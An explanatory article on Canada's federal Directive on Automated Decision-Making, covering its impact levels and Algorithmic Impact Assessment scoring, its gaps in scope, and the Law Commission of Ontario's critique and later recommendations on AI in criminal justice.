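# Nye Thomas and the Law Commission of Ontario on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

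## What the Directive requires and why the Law Commission called it a model

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a set of binding rules that Canada's federal government wrote for its own departments. It applies when a department uses software to make, or help make, a decision about a person or a business, such as whether to grant a benefit or let someone into the country. Before launching a system, the department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The level determines how much notice, explanation, expert review and human control the department must provide. The rules took effect on 1 April 2019 and cover systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

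In April 2021 the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) published a long study of the Directive and its counterparts abroad. The LCO called the Directive a model for the rest of Canada, but also thought that it covered too little, gave nobody a right to enforce it and did too little to involve the communities most exposed to automated decision-making systems.

### The Law Commission and its 2021 paper

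The LCO is Ontario's law reform agency. It studies areas of law, such as defamation, class actions and small estates, and recommends changes. It is independent, and no ministry has to follow its recommendations, though by its own account its reports have led to legislative amendments, and judges cite them. It is based at Osgoode Hall Law School at York University in Toronto. Its funders are the school, the university, the Law Foundation of Ontario and the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers.

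Nye Thomas, the LCO's executive director, wrote *Regulating AI* (2021) with Erin Chochla, a student scholar there, and Susie Lindsay, its counsel. They wrote in the LCO's name throughout, so the paper's positions are the LCO's and not Thomas's alone.

They started with the United States, where judges in criminal courts used statistical risk scores to help decide on bail and sentences. The LCO had examined this practice in an earlier paper, from October 2020. Many people had welcomed the scores as a progressive reform that would curb racist decision-making, but within a few years opinion had turned against them because of racial bias in the tools, poor data, secrecy and a lack of legal accountability. The Loomis case came to symbolize the secrecy. A Wisconsin judge relied in part on a commercial tool called COMPAS when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison, and in 2016 the state's Supreme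 Court refused to order the tool's disclosure.

The LCO saw an opportunity in Canada's slower adoption. "In Canada, these technologies haven't been developed extensively," Thomas said in Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021), arguing that governments could therefore write the rules before the systems did harm. Nobody could say how many systems Canadian governments already ran, because there was no central list. Thomas and colleagues noted that the systems often came to light through freedom of information requests, press reports or a search of procurement websites. The Directive was the only Canadian text of its kind, so any province that wanted to regulate would probably begin by reading it.

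### How a department complies

The Treasury Board, a committee of the federal cabinet that sets management rules for departments, issued the Directive under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act and a clause of its own Policy on Service and Digital. The Directive is therefore an internal government order, not a statute. The Board's staff, the Secretariat, maintain the text and the questionnaire.

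The Directive has changed several times, so a claim about it may not hold for every version. The version closest to the LCO's paper is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which came out at the end of March 2021, about two weeks before the paper. This section describes that version unless a later one is cited.

The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the program that uses the system, or another person named by the head of the department, is responsible for meeting the Directive's requirements. This puts the duty on whoever runs the benefit or permit scheme rather than on the computing staff or the vendor. About 97 federal institutions have to comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Secretariat updated in June 2025.

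Whether a system falls under the rules depends on two definitions. An administrative decision is one that an authorized official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. An automated decision system is any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker. Because the definition includes "assists", an officer who reads a computer's risk score and then signs the refusal personally is still using an automated decision system. Under the Government of Canada guide, even software that summarizes a client's file counts if an officer uses the summary to judge eligibility. Some systems are excluded, including national security systems.

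Suppose a department wants software to read benefit applications and recommend approval or refusal. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text, the department must consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept and assess security risks during development. Before launch, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), set up tests for unintended bias in the data, and check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. Once the system is running, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule, publish information on how well the system works, and tell applicants how they can challenge a decision. If the software's scope changes, the department must update the AIA.

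If the department licenses the software from a company, it must also hold a copy of every released version. The government keeps the right to test the system, and to let outside auditors test it, when needed for an investigation or court case. This helps prevent another Loomis, but the clause gives a person whose benefit the department has refused no way to examine the system.

All these duties apply at every impact level. So does a duty to explain decisions, although at Level I a page of frequently asked questions about common results is enough. Notice was not required at Level I in 2021. The body of the Directive states the duty in general terms but leaves the details to an appendix, which that year listed "None" for notice at Level I. Thomas and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that departments must announce their use of automation on websites whatever the impact level. (The LCO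 also quoted a duty to post notice "on relevant websites", where the March 2021 text has "through all service delivery channels in use", so it had probably worked from an earlier version.) *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, a column on the legal website Slaw, made more errors. It listed notice, staff training and human intervention among the duties that apply to all systems, but a Level I system in 2021 needed none of the three.

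Later amendments have added to the common duties. Since April 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's amended *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required departments to test a system's underlying model, as well as its data, for bias and to keep the data traceable. The core duties have remained, and in October 2025 the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page still listed legal consultation, testing and monitoring of outcomes, and information about recourse as examples of duties that do not vary with the impact level.

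### What rises with the impact level

The four levels describe how hard a decision could hit people's rights, health or economic interests, or an ecosystem, and how long the effect would last. Level I effects are brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and short-term, and Level III effects are high and hard to reverse. At Level IV they are very high and permanent. The appendix to the 2021 text then sets the safeguards:

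| Safeguard (2021 text) | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice through every channel the service uses | The same, plus published documentation: how the system works, results of any audits, a description of the training data | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | With every decision that denies a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
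| Peer review | None | One expert, or specifications in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | Two experts, or specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Human involvement | None needed | None needed | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

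Most of the paperwork begins at Level II, but the change an applicant would care about most comes at Level III. A Level II system may refuse someone a benefit with no person involved, whereas at Level III a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system before it runs.

The 2023 amendments kept this structure and added requirements. At Level II and above, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now required departments to publish each peer review, or at least a plain-language summary, and to carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's standard method for assessing how a measure affects different groups. Explanations also had to mention recourse where appropriate.

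In November 2024 the Secretariat circulated a draft of further changes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice and staff training to Level I and letting humans override the system at the two lower levels. It also proposed removing the option of publishing in a journal instead of consulting experts. This draft was not the final wording of the 2025 amendments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page of October 2025 confirms that higher levels still require more demanding peer review and more human involvement.

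### Why the Law Commission praised it

Thomas and colleagues at the LCO agreed with Access Now, an international digital rights group, that the Directive was "pioneering". They called it "a sophisticated and proactive initiative" compared with many of the alternatives abroad, most of which were ethics guidelines. By April 2020 the German organization AlgorithmWatch had counted more than 160 sets of principles and frameworks for automated decisions, few of which were binding.

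For its comparison, the LCO chose one of the best assessment lists, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had drawn up for developers. Its questions fell under seven headings, ranging from human oversight to accountability. Some were searching; one asked whether developers had consulted affected communities, such as elderly or disabled people, about the right definition of fairness. But the group meant the list for self-assessment, and organizations could use whichever parts they chose. The LCO also found it vague on legal compliance. A Canadian department, by contrast, had to complete the AIA for every system within the Directive's scope and publish the results. This difference decided the matter for the LCO, because a government is hardly accountable if it can skip awkward questions.

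The LCO compared the Directive's approach to risk with that of the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020. The White Paper proposed new legal duties only for "high-risk" applications. An application counted as high-risk only if significant risks were likely both in its sector and from the particular use. All other applications would get a voluntary label. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that this would leave people without adequate protection from systems that could infringe their fundamental rights. Other critics asked who would decide what was low-risk and what would happen to the cases in between.

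The Directive avoids much of this. It has two levels for in-between cases, and a department that gives its system the lowest rating still has to test for bias, consult its lawyers and tell people what recourse they have. A wrong rating therefore does less harm than it would have under the White Paper, which exempted systems below the line from all the new duties, though it can still deprive an applicant of a human decision-maker.

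The LCO's last reason came from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. Canadian courts hold public decision-makers to a duty of procedural fairness, which includes notice, a hearing, reasons and an open mind, and which is stricter when more is at stake. The Directive's sliding scale works the same way. Courts usually enforce the duty only after someone challenges a decision. Under the Directive, the department considers fairness while it is still designing the system, because it has to answer the AIA's questions about whether the software can give reasons, whether it keeps a record of each decision and who had authority to make it, and whether a human can override it. Thomas and colleagues called this "procedural fairness by design", a phrase from the law professor Teresa Scassa. They found little like it elsewhere, and Access Now had repeatedly found due process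 missing from national AI strategies.

Asking whether a system can produce reasons does not ensure that the reasons are good, and the LCO conceded that nobody yet knew what the Directive's "meaningful explanation" would mean in practice. It also conceded that departments had been under the full rules for only a year and that there was "little practical or legal experience to draw upon". The LCO was therefore praising the Directive's design, with no record of performance to judge.

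It also attached three conditions to its support for regulating by risk:

- Governments must be open about how they arrive at a system's risk rating, because a department that understates the risk, on purpose or by accident, also escapes the safeguards.
- Two grades are too few. The LCO did not insist that four was the right number, which it left to experience, but it wanted the federal government to answer publicly for any change to the levels or the criteria.
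- Some duties must apply to every system, however harmless it looks.

The Directive already had four levels and common duties. Openness about the rating was the harder demand, because the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire.

Thomas gave a measured public assessment of the Directive. "It's got strengths and it's got some gaps," he told Law360 Canada on 28 April 2021, adding that it was a good model to build on. He singled out the gap in criminal justice, where the Directive does not apply. He also described the "black box problem" lawyers face, which is that anyone who wants to challenge a system must first find out how it works, and that is very difficult. He was more urgent in Canadian Lawyer's *The train is coming*, where he said public sector interest in these systems was "exploding" and the Directive, though a good start, was limited in scope. The LCO wanted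 the provinces to follow the Directive and go further than Ottawa by putting the rules into legislation.

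## What the Directive leaves out

The LCO's first complaint about the Directive was that it covered too little. Thomas and colleagues listed its limits in 2021. Their list mostly matches the March 2021 text, but they misread the text on one point.

### The limits the LCO found

In 2021 the Directive applied to systems "used to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client". The decision had to be administrative, made under a power that came from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and it had to concern a particular client. The LCO correctly concluded that software used to support policy decisions was outside the rules. In its June 2025 guide, the Government of Canada gives policy support as an example of AI outside the scope, though it asks departments to consider complying anyway.

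The LCO was also right that the Directive covered only external services, meaning those the government delivers to people outside it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives employment insurance and passports as examples. Software that ranked applicants for a federal job was therefore exempt, although losing out on a job can harm someone as much as losing a benefit.

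The Directive also exempted national security systems and seven agents of Parliament. These agents are independent officers who watch over the government, including the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. One argument for exempting them is that a cabinet committee weakens its auditor's independence by giving the auditor orders. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text, these officers, agencies and Crown corporations (companies the government owns) could sign an agreement to adopt the rules, but nobody could make them sign. The LCO reported all of this correctly.

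The LCO misread when the Directive applies. Thomas and colleagues wrote that it applied only to systems "in production" when it came into effect. The text does limit the Directive to systems in production, but this excludes systems in test environments and has nothing to do with dates. On the LCO's reading, every system launched later would have been exempt. Another clause applies the Directive to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, which is nearly the opposite.

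That clause creates a gap that the LCO's list omits. A department that bought its software in March 2020 could keep using it for years without completing an AIA. The June 2025 guide narrows the gap by treating an old system as new once the department changes it significantly, such as by upgrading its analysis or applying it to a different group of people. Security patches and routine maintenance don't count, so an old system without significant changes stays outside the rules.

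### When a score counts as a decision

Federal officials told the LCO that it was hard to say what counts as a decision. They gave it a list of seven things that software might do for an official, meant to help departments tell a system with a real role in decisions from one that merely digitizes the paperwork. Suppose a department wants software to catch fraud among people who claim a benefit. At each step on the list, the software might do the following:

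1. Present relevant information: it shows the officer the claimant's earlier claims.
2. Alert the officer to unusual conditions: it points out that five claimants share a bank account.
3. Present information from other sources, or "data matching": it finds payroll records that conflict with the claim.
4. Provide an assessment: it gives the claim a fraud risk of 87 out of 100.
5. Recommend an option: it advises the officer to suspend payment.
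6. Make a partial or intermediate decision: it suspends payment until an officer has investigated.
7. Make the final decision: it rejects the claim.

Thomas and colleagues thought that anyone would call the last three steps decisions, and accepted that the first two might not qualify. They insisted that the two in the middle, data matching and scoring, also counted, because they "may sound innocuous, but are not". Some of the most disputed systems in the world stop at these middle steps. In the Loomis case, COMPAS produced a score and the judge decided the sentence. SyRI, a Dutch system, looked for likely fraud, and a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores the risk to children.

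The example shows why the LCO kept its position. An officer with 400 claims and time to check 20 will start with the highest scores. The person who scored 87 faces an investigation and perhaps a late payment, while the person who scored 12 hears nothing, even though the software recommended neither outcome. If the rules covered only recommendations and final decisions, a supplier could avoid them by removing the line that advises suspension and still displaying the score.

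The 2021 text defined an automated decision system to include technology that "assists" an official's judgement, but its scope clause covered only systems used to "recommend or make" a decision. A system that only produces a score arguably does neither. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat closed this gap in April 2023 by adding "a related assessment about a client". The Government of Canada guide now puts data matching, scores and estimates of the probability of fraud within scope, so the LCO's criticism on this point has been addressed.

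Steps 1 and 2 now depend on whether the software assists or replaces human judgement. An alert from a model that has learned what looks suspicious would probably count as doing so. Checking that the applicant has filled in every mandatory field would not, nor would applying a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

Even a generous definition of "decision" misses many choices and actions that affect people or communities. The law professor Teresa Scassa pointed out that these are not formally decisions and "remain without specific governance". Under the guide, for example, a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers is within scope, but one that directs the public to government websites is not. If the second chatbot sends a newcomer to the wrong page and the newcomer never applies for a benefit, there is no refusal for the government to explain or the newcomer to appeal.

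### Police, bail and sentencing

The LCO considered criminal justice the most serious omission. Its argument depended on the word "administrative". If the Directive governs only administrative decisions, the federal government could apparently adopt predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it), facial recognition, or risk scores for bail and sentencing without following any of the Directive's rules. The LCO hedged this claim with "suggests" and "appears", and it needed to, because the argument is much stronger for some of these tools than for others.

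The objection to the Directive's scope is strongest for bail and sentencing. Judges make those decisions and are not officials of a federal department, so the decisions fall outside the Directive's definition however broadly one reads "administrative". A Canadian court could use a tool like COMPAS without anyone completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

It is harder to say whether the Directive covers federal investigators. The June 2025 guide gives "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" as an example of an administrative decision. It also covers the use of facial recognition to pick out people for additional scrutiny. On a plain reading, a federal investigator who opens a file because software has flagged someone is using a system that needs an AIA. The definition of an administrative decision does not exempt the police. Officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police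 (RCMP), the federal force, exercise powers under Acts of Parliament, and an arrest affects a person's rights.

However, this is only one line of guidance, and its example is narrow. It concerns the start of an investigation into an individual, so it does not cover software used to decide which streets police patrol. It is unclear whether the Directive applies to software used later in an investigation to search a seized phone or interpret a DNA sample. The guide tells departments to ask their lawyers when they are unsure whether a decision is administrative. It never mentions criminal investigations, and the example may refer to benefit fraud or staff misconduct. Tools that are part of a national security system are exempt in any case.

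The LCO was right about the courts, but its claim looks too broad as applied to federal investigators, at least under the government's current interpretation. The LCO could not have known this in 2021 because the government had not yet published the guide.

Most of the police forces that worried the LCO were local, so rewording the Directive would not have affected them. By 2021, facial recognition was confirmed to be in use by police in Toronto, Calgary, Edmonton and Ottawa, and by five more regional forces in Ontario.

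### What better drafting could not fix

The Treasury Board can rewrite the clauses on scope at any time, but its authority extends only to certain federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada, which promotes foreign investment, are outside the Directive because of their own statutes. The Canadian Armed Forces are outside because, unlike the Department of National Defence, they are not a "department" under the Financial Administration Act. Only Parliament could change these exclusions. The revenue agency is probably the most important to ordinary people, since it assesses their taxes and pays family benefits, but the LCO does not name it in its list of the Directive's limits.

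Federal directives cannot bind provinces, cities, school boards, child welfare agencies, universities, hospitals or most police services. Thomas and colleagues estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of public institutions could use high-impact systems with no dedicated rules, and called this gap "alarming". They sensibly discussed it separately from the Directive's own exemptions, since it is not a defect in the Directive. They proposed that provinces, cities and other public bodies write their own rules, using the Directive as a starting point.

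This gap is arguably larger than all the drafting problems combined. Many of the high-impact systems on the LCO's list, such as those for predicting child abuse, flagging violent students and allocating housing, are mainly the responsibility of provincial or local bodies.

Provinces and cities run most police services, but Parliament makes the criminal law for the whole country. Parliament could, for example, require a warrant before any police service uses facial recognition. That would take a statute, which is one reason the LCO does not simply ask for a longer Directive in its later proposals on criminal justice.

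### What the amendments changed

| Limit in 2021 | Position after the 2023 and 2025 changes |
|---|---|
| External services only | Removed in April 2023 |
| Systems that "recommend or make" a decision | Widened in April 2023 to include related assessments |
| Administrative decisions only | Remains |
| Decisions "about a client" | Remains, but federal employees now count |
| No national security systems | Remains, through a separate policy |
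| Agents of Parliament exempt | Probably removed in 2025 |
| No systems in test environments | Remains, but pilots that affect real clients are covered |
| No systems from before April 2020 | Remains, unless the department significantly modifies the system |

The biggest change, in 2023, extended the rules to the government's treatment of its own staff. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) gave hiring, performance management and security screening as examples. Departments had until 25 April 2024 to bring existing systems into line with the new measures.

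The 2021 text of the Directive stated the national security exemption outright. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat left that clause out in 2023, so someone reading only the Directive might think the exemption had ended. It remains in the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy to which the Directive belongs. In its guide, the Government of Canada asks departments that use national security systems for administrative decisions to follow every requirement they can without harming national security, and notes that they can sometimes publish an AIA. The Directive does not require departments to follow this advice.

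The fourth review was meant to cover more organizations. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended deleting the exemption for agents of Parliament, and the November 2024 draft did so. Consultation ran until 8 January 2025 and publication was planned for late spring, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page. The guide of 24 June 2025 names the revenue agency and Invest in Canada as examples of excluded institutions and does not mention agents of Parliament, which suggests that the exemption was deleted.

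The Government of Canada draft dropped the option of a formal agreement for bodies that remain outside the Directive and only encouraged them to meet the requirements as good practice. That seems a small step backwards, since an agency that signs an agreement has at least made a commitment.

The same draft exempted systems used solely for research and experimentation, and defined "production" to include beta tests whose results affect real people. The guide takes the same approach, so a department cannot avoid the rules by calling a live system a pilot. The guide also confirms that the LCO misread the clause.

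The review also considered bans. A Government of Canada presentation set the goal of identifying when automated systems pose an unacceptable risk. The LCO had raised the question of bans in 2021, citing San Francisco and Boston, which had banned city agencies from using facial recognition. But the November 2024 draft contained no bans.

### The LCO's criminal justice project

In October 2025 the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) still considered the Directive too narrow. Its *National Sprint on Canada's AI Strategy* (2025), a submission to a 30-day federal consultation, described the Directive as "less inclusive than administrative law generally". One of the submission's four recommendations was that Ottawa commit to addressing AI in criminal justice, including systems used by police and criminal courts. The LCO argued that criminal justice had adopted AI faster and more widely than any other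 sector, and that the potential effects on people's rights, including their liberty, were greatest there.

The submission credited some police forces with making a start. The RCMP, for example, had a program for bringing in new technologies, and the Toronto police had an AI policy. But most police services could still adopt facial recognition or predictive policing without telling the public. No law prohibited real-time mass surveillance, and no rules dealt specifically with AI evidence such as deepfakes.

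The Law Commission of Ontario also stated that nobody in Canada had a federal or provincial duty to assess how a criminal justice AI system would affect Charter rights, human rights or privacy. The Directive cannot bind local police, so it gives them no such duty, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the guidance on investigations and facial recognition that the federal government had already published. If that guidance extends to the RCMP, some federal police tools already need an AIA, which includes questions about effects on rights. The submission did not discuss this.

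It offered no detailed rules for criminal justice but promised them in a report due in spring 2026. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* came out about half a year late, on 22 October 2026, with 29 recommendations. According to the commission's *Project Overview*, it was the first comprehensive study of AI in Canada's criminal justice system. Ryan Fritsch, the commission's policy counsel, led the project, and Thomas co-wrote its earlier issue papers. The advisory committee included people from the Toronto police, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the offices of Ontario's senior judges.

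Most of the recommendations are for Ontario. The LCO wants a provincial statute that sets basic requirements for AI in criminal justice, a framework that sorts uses by risk, a public AI register and standardized risk assessments. It also wants a dedicated supervisory body. Until that body exists, existing institutions such as the province's Inspector General of Policing would take on extra duties. Other recommendations would help accused people and their lawyers deal with AI in court. Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* reported the LCO's warning that inaction would expose people to more police surveillance and privacy violations.

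Ontario is a sensible place to start because the province controls much of policing. Ottawa's role is mainly in evidence, where the LCO proposes specific rules for material created or enhanced by AI and notes that the two levels of government share responsibility. An Ontario statute would not settle how far the Directive applies to the RCMP, but the Treasury Board could do that by adding a sentence.

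## The Algorithmic Impact Assessment, outside review and public participation

A department determines its own system's impact level by filling in the AIA. The questionnaire has grown since the LCO studied it. Thomas and colleagues counted about 60 questions in 2021. A later version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

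### From answers to an impact level

Departments complete the AIA twice, first at the start of the design phase and again just before launch to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the second version on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to use a team with mixed expertise and to involve their privacy officials, lawyers and diversity specialists. After launch, departments must review the assessment regularly, on a schedule they choose.

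Each answer carries points, up to a maximum for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

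The calculation then has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation points come to at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise deduct nothing.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

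Suppose a hypothetical system that sorts visa applications collects 90 risk points, or 53%. If the department has 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III, where the 2023 text of the Directive requires a person to make the final decision. A 62nd mitigation point lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system at Level II, where the software may refuse applicants by itself. Rewarding careful preparation makes sense, but this deduction is all or nothing, and the department scores its own mitigation measures. The deduction moves any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II. It can also move a system with 149 of the 169 risk points from Level IV to Level III, which removes the need for Treasury Board approval.

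The impact questions, which cover the harm a decision could do, carry 52 points, fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II. A real system that dangerous would also pick up points elsewhere, but it would need 35 of them to reach Level III. Because the score combines the severity of the effects with data sources and project details, it can put a system at a lower level than the Directive's own definitions suggest.

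Missing information can also lower the score, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it makes the system look safer than anyone knows it to be when the question is about risk. The second assessment should correct this if the department has found the answer by then.

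The written answers in a published assessment can be more revealing than the score. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system that helps Employment Insurance officers concentrate on the critical tasks in their workload. When asked how it would confine the system to the client needs it had identified, the department replied that "strict adherence" to the Secretariat's guidelines was crucial and described the approval process. This is little more than a promise to follow the Directive, which was already mandatory. But the department also described a concrete safeguard, in which agents manually check a random selection of the claims where they expect no change in benefits. Without such checks, a claim that the model wrongly set aside might never reach an officer.

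### Five additions

In 2021 Thomas and colleagues wanted departments to include five more things in their impact assessments. Later amendments supplied some of them:

| Proposed addition | Position now |
|---|---|
| A clear purpose, including how the system serves the objectives of a statute | Partly met. Departments give their reasons for automating and say whether they need new legal authority, but the Secretariat's outline of the tool mentions no link to statutory objectives. |
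| Assurances of compliance with the Charter and human rights law, and a description of effects on rights | Partly met. The AIA covers effects on rights and freedoms, but a description of effects is not an assurance of compliance. |
| A clear account of how to challenge a decision | Largely met. Since 2023, explanations must mention recourse where appropriate, and a general description must be available through the AIA. |
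| Assurances of good practice in collecting, keeping, managing and testing data | Largely met. Since 2023, data must be traceable, protected and lawfully handled, and departments must test the model as well as the data. |
| Assurances of public participation in design, development and evaluation | Not met. Departments report on any consultation but need not consult the public. |

The Secretariat's staff had reached similar conclusions about purpose and data. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found that departments did not have to justify their decision to adopt AI. They also found that the Directive governed the data going into a system but neglected its outputs, such as scores and rankings.

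The need for the LCO's request about the Charter is less obvious, because the Charter binds the federal government whether or not the Directive mentions it. Thomas and colleagues conceded that the wording was "potentially technically unnecessary", but noted that the Directive named administrative law principles and otherwise referred only to "applicable" laws. They argued that an express commitment would add legal certainty and reassure people worried about racist systems. If the department also had to publish its assessment of Charter compliance, a refused applicant's lawyer would have a written position to test.

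The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) moved in this direction by proposing that departments test systems for anything that might infringe "human rights and freedoms" and monitor their compliance with human rights obligations. Neither clause mentioned the Charter. The review also proposed asking whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postal code can be for race. A specific question like that is probably more useful than a general assurance, which an official can sign without looking at the data. The current AIA does cover how well a system performs for people with different identity factors.

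### Who checks the answers

For most systems, no official outside the department has to approve the AIA before launch. The LCO admired a stricter bill in Washington State. Its original version would have required agencies to send a detailed report to the state's Chief Privacy Officer and get approval before using a system. A substitute version replaced this requirement with an annual public inventory, which would have stated whether an independent third party had tested each system for bias.

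The Directive relies on peer review instead. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the AIA against the department's documents to confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. This is a useful check on self-assessment, but peer review applies only from Level II, so nobody reviews a mistaken Level I rating.

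The department chooses the reviewers, vets them for conflicts of interest and pays any fee. The reviewers may be public servants, and even at Level IV the 2023 text allows experts from Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the government's electronic intelligence agency. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends choosing people from outside the department and warns that two departments reviewing each other's work may look biased, but it offers both points only as best practice. The final report goes to the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the program, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

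Thomas and colleagues were therefore right that independent review was "possible, but not guaranteed". They wanted to make it mandatory and base it on standards that the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofit groups, had written for criminal justice risk assessment tools. Those standards would open a tool's design and training data to researchers and require regular published audits, with an independent body overseeing them. The LCO also wanted the reviewers to include data scientists, legal representatives and members of the communities most affected.

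The federal guide recommends including affected groups "where possible", but its other conditions make this difficult. An expert reviewer normally needs at least five years of relevant work experience, although a department may accept a mix of education and experience. Reviewers must also be able to get the appropriate security clearance, which is reasonable for anyone who sees confidential files or source code. But someone who knows a benefit program from years of receiving benefits will rarely qualify as an expert under these rules, so a department would have to consult that person separately.

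### Participation before, during and after

Thomas and colleagues called public participation the starting point for regulation and wanted governments to invite the public's views before, during and after a system's initial development. They argued that Indigenous, racialized and other marginalized communities may be better placed than academics or regulators to identify some of the risks and benefits. A tenant who has dealt with a housing office for ten years may know about errors in its records that a data scientist would miss. Because these communities may also face barriers to taking part, the LCO wanted governments to support their participation as well as invite it.

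The LCO drew its warning from New York City, where a task force had studied the city's automated decision systems. Community advocates and nonprofit groups attacked the task force's report, and many complained that the public had had too little say. The LCO saw the same complaints in two Canadian disputes, over carding (the police practice of stopping people and recording their details) and over Sidewalk Labs (a Google sister company that had planned a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront).

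These cases show that a government can lose public trust by leaving people out. They are weaker evidence that participation improves the systems, and the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) claimed only that participation was "likely to promote good governance". *Accountable AI* (2022), an LCO report whose principal author was Susie Lindsay, made a better argument for participation. Software contains legal and policy choices, such as how high a fraud score must be before an officer investigates. When developers settle such a choice in code, the public may have no chance to object. The report asked Ontario to commit to public participation in every phase of regulating and developing AI, and not to deploy high-risk systems until the province had adopted its framework for trustworthy AI.

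The federal AIA gives departments little reason to consult. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that earned none of those 10 could still score 67, or 87%, and qualify for the full deduction. The questions have improved, however, since the LCO saw them in 2021, when they covered the extent of consultation and who took part. Departments now also report when they consulted, whether anyone raised concerns and how they will deal with the feedback, so readers of the published AIA can tell more easily whether a consultation was a formality.

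### How many systems, and how many assessments

No one can judge how well departments comply without knowing how many systems need an AIA. In 2021 Thomas and colleagues recommended mandatory AI registers, which are public lists of the systems a government uses. The best-known model came from Amsterdam and Helsinki, and people could use Helsinki's register to read about each system and send feedback. Ontario had its own public catalogue, which in March 2021 described eight tools, including a COVID-19 screening questionnaire for people entering courthouses. The LCO wanted to make the catalogue mandatory across the provincial government.

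The LCO wanted governments to disclose much more about systems with significant effects, including their training data, the weight given to each factor and the thresholds behind each score. Many officials worried that people would use these details to game the systems. That worry is reasonable for fraud detection, where a claimant who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it, but it is a much weaker argument against disclosing that a system exists.

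For the third review, in 2022–23, Bitar and colleagues found that only five AIAs had been posted on the federal portal since the Directive took effect in April 2019. They pointed out that older systems were exempt and that the pandemic had diverted staff, and they thought many institutions might not have known about the Directive. Without a list of systems, nobody could tell how much of the low count was due to neglect. The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the Directive. The rules also set no deadline for publishing an AIA, so a department could wait until well into a system's life. The 2023 amendments required publication before launch.

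More institutions have used the AIA since then. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, named the federal employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the RCMP among them. Some of the RCMP's systems therefore go through the process, though not necessarily any that it uses in criminal investigations. The group also reported that the Secretariat had changed the scoring method over the years, so Level II ratings from different years may not mean the same thing.

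In September 2025 there was still no "full and complete list" of federal AI, according to Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official quoted by Global News (2025). The government launched a register two months later. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), federal AI systems date back as far as 1994, and the register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The Government of Canada called this first version a "minimum viable product". Officials assembled it from existing sources, including AIAs, answers to questions in Parliament and access to information requests, through which the public had long learned of government systems.

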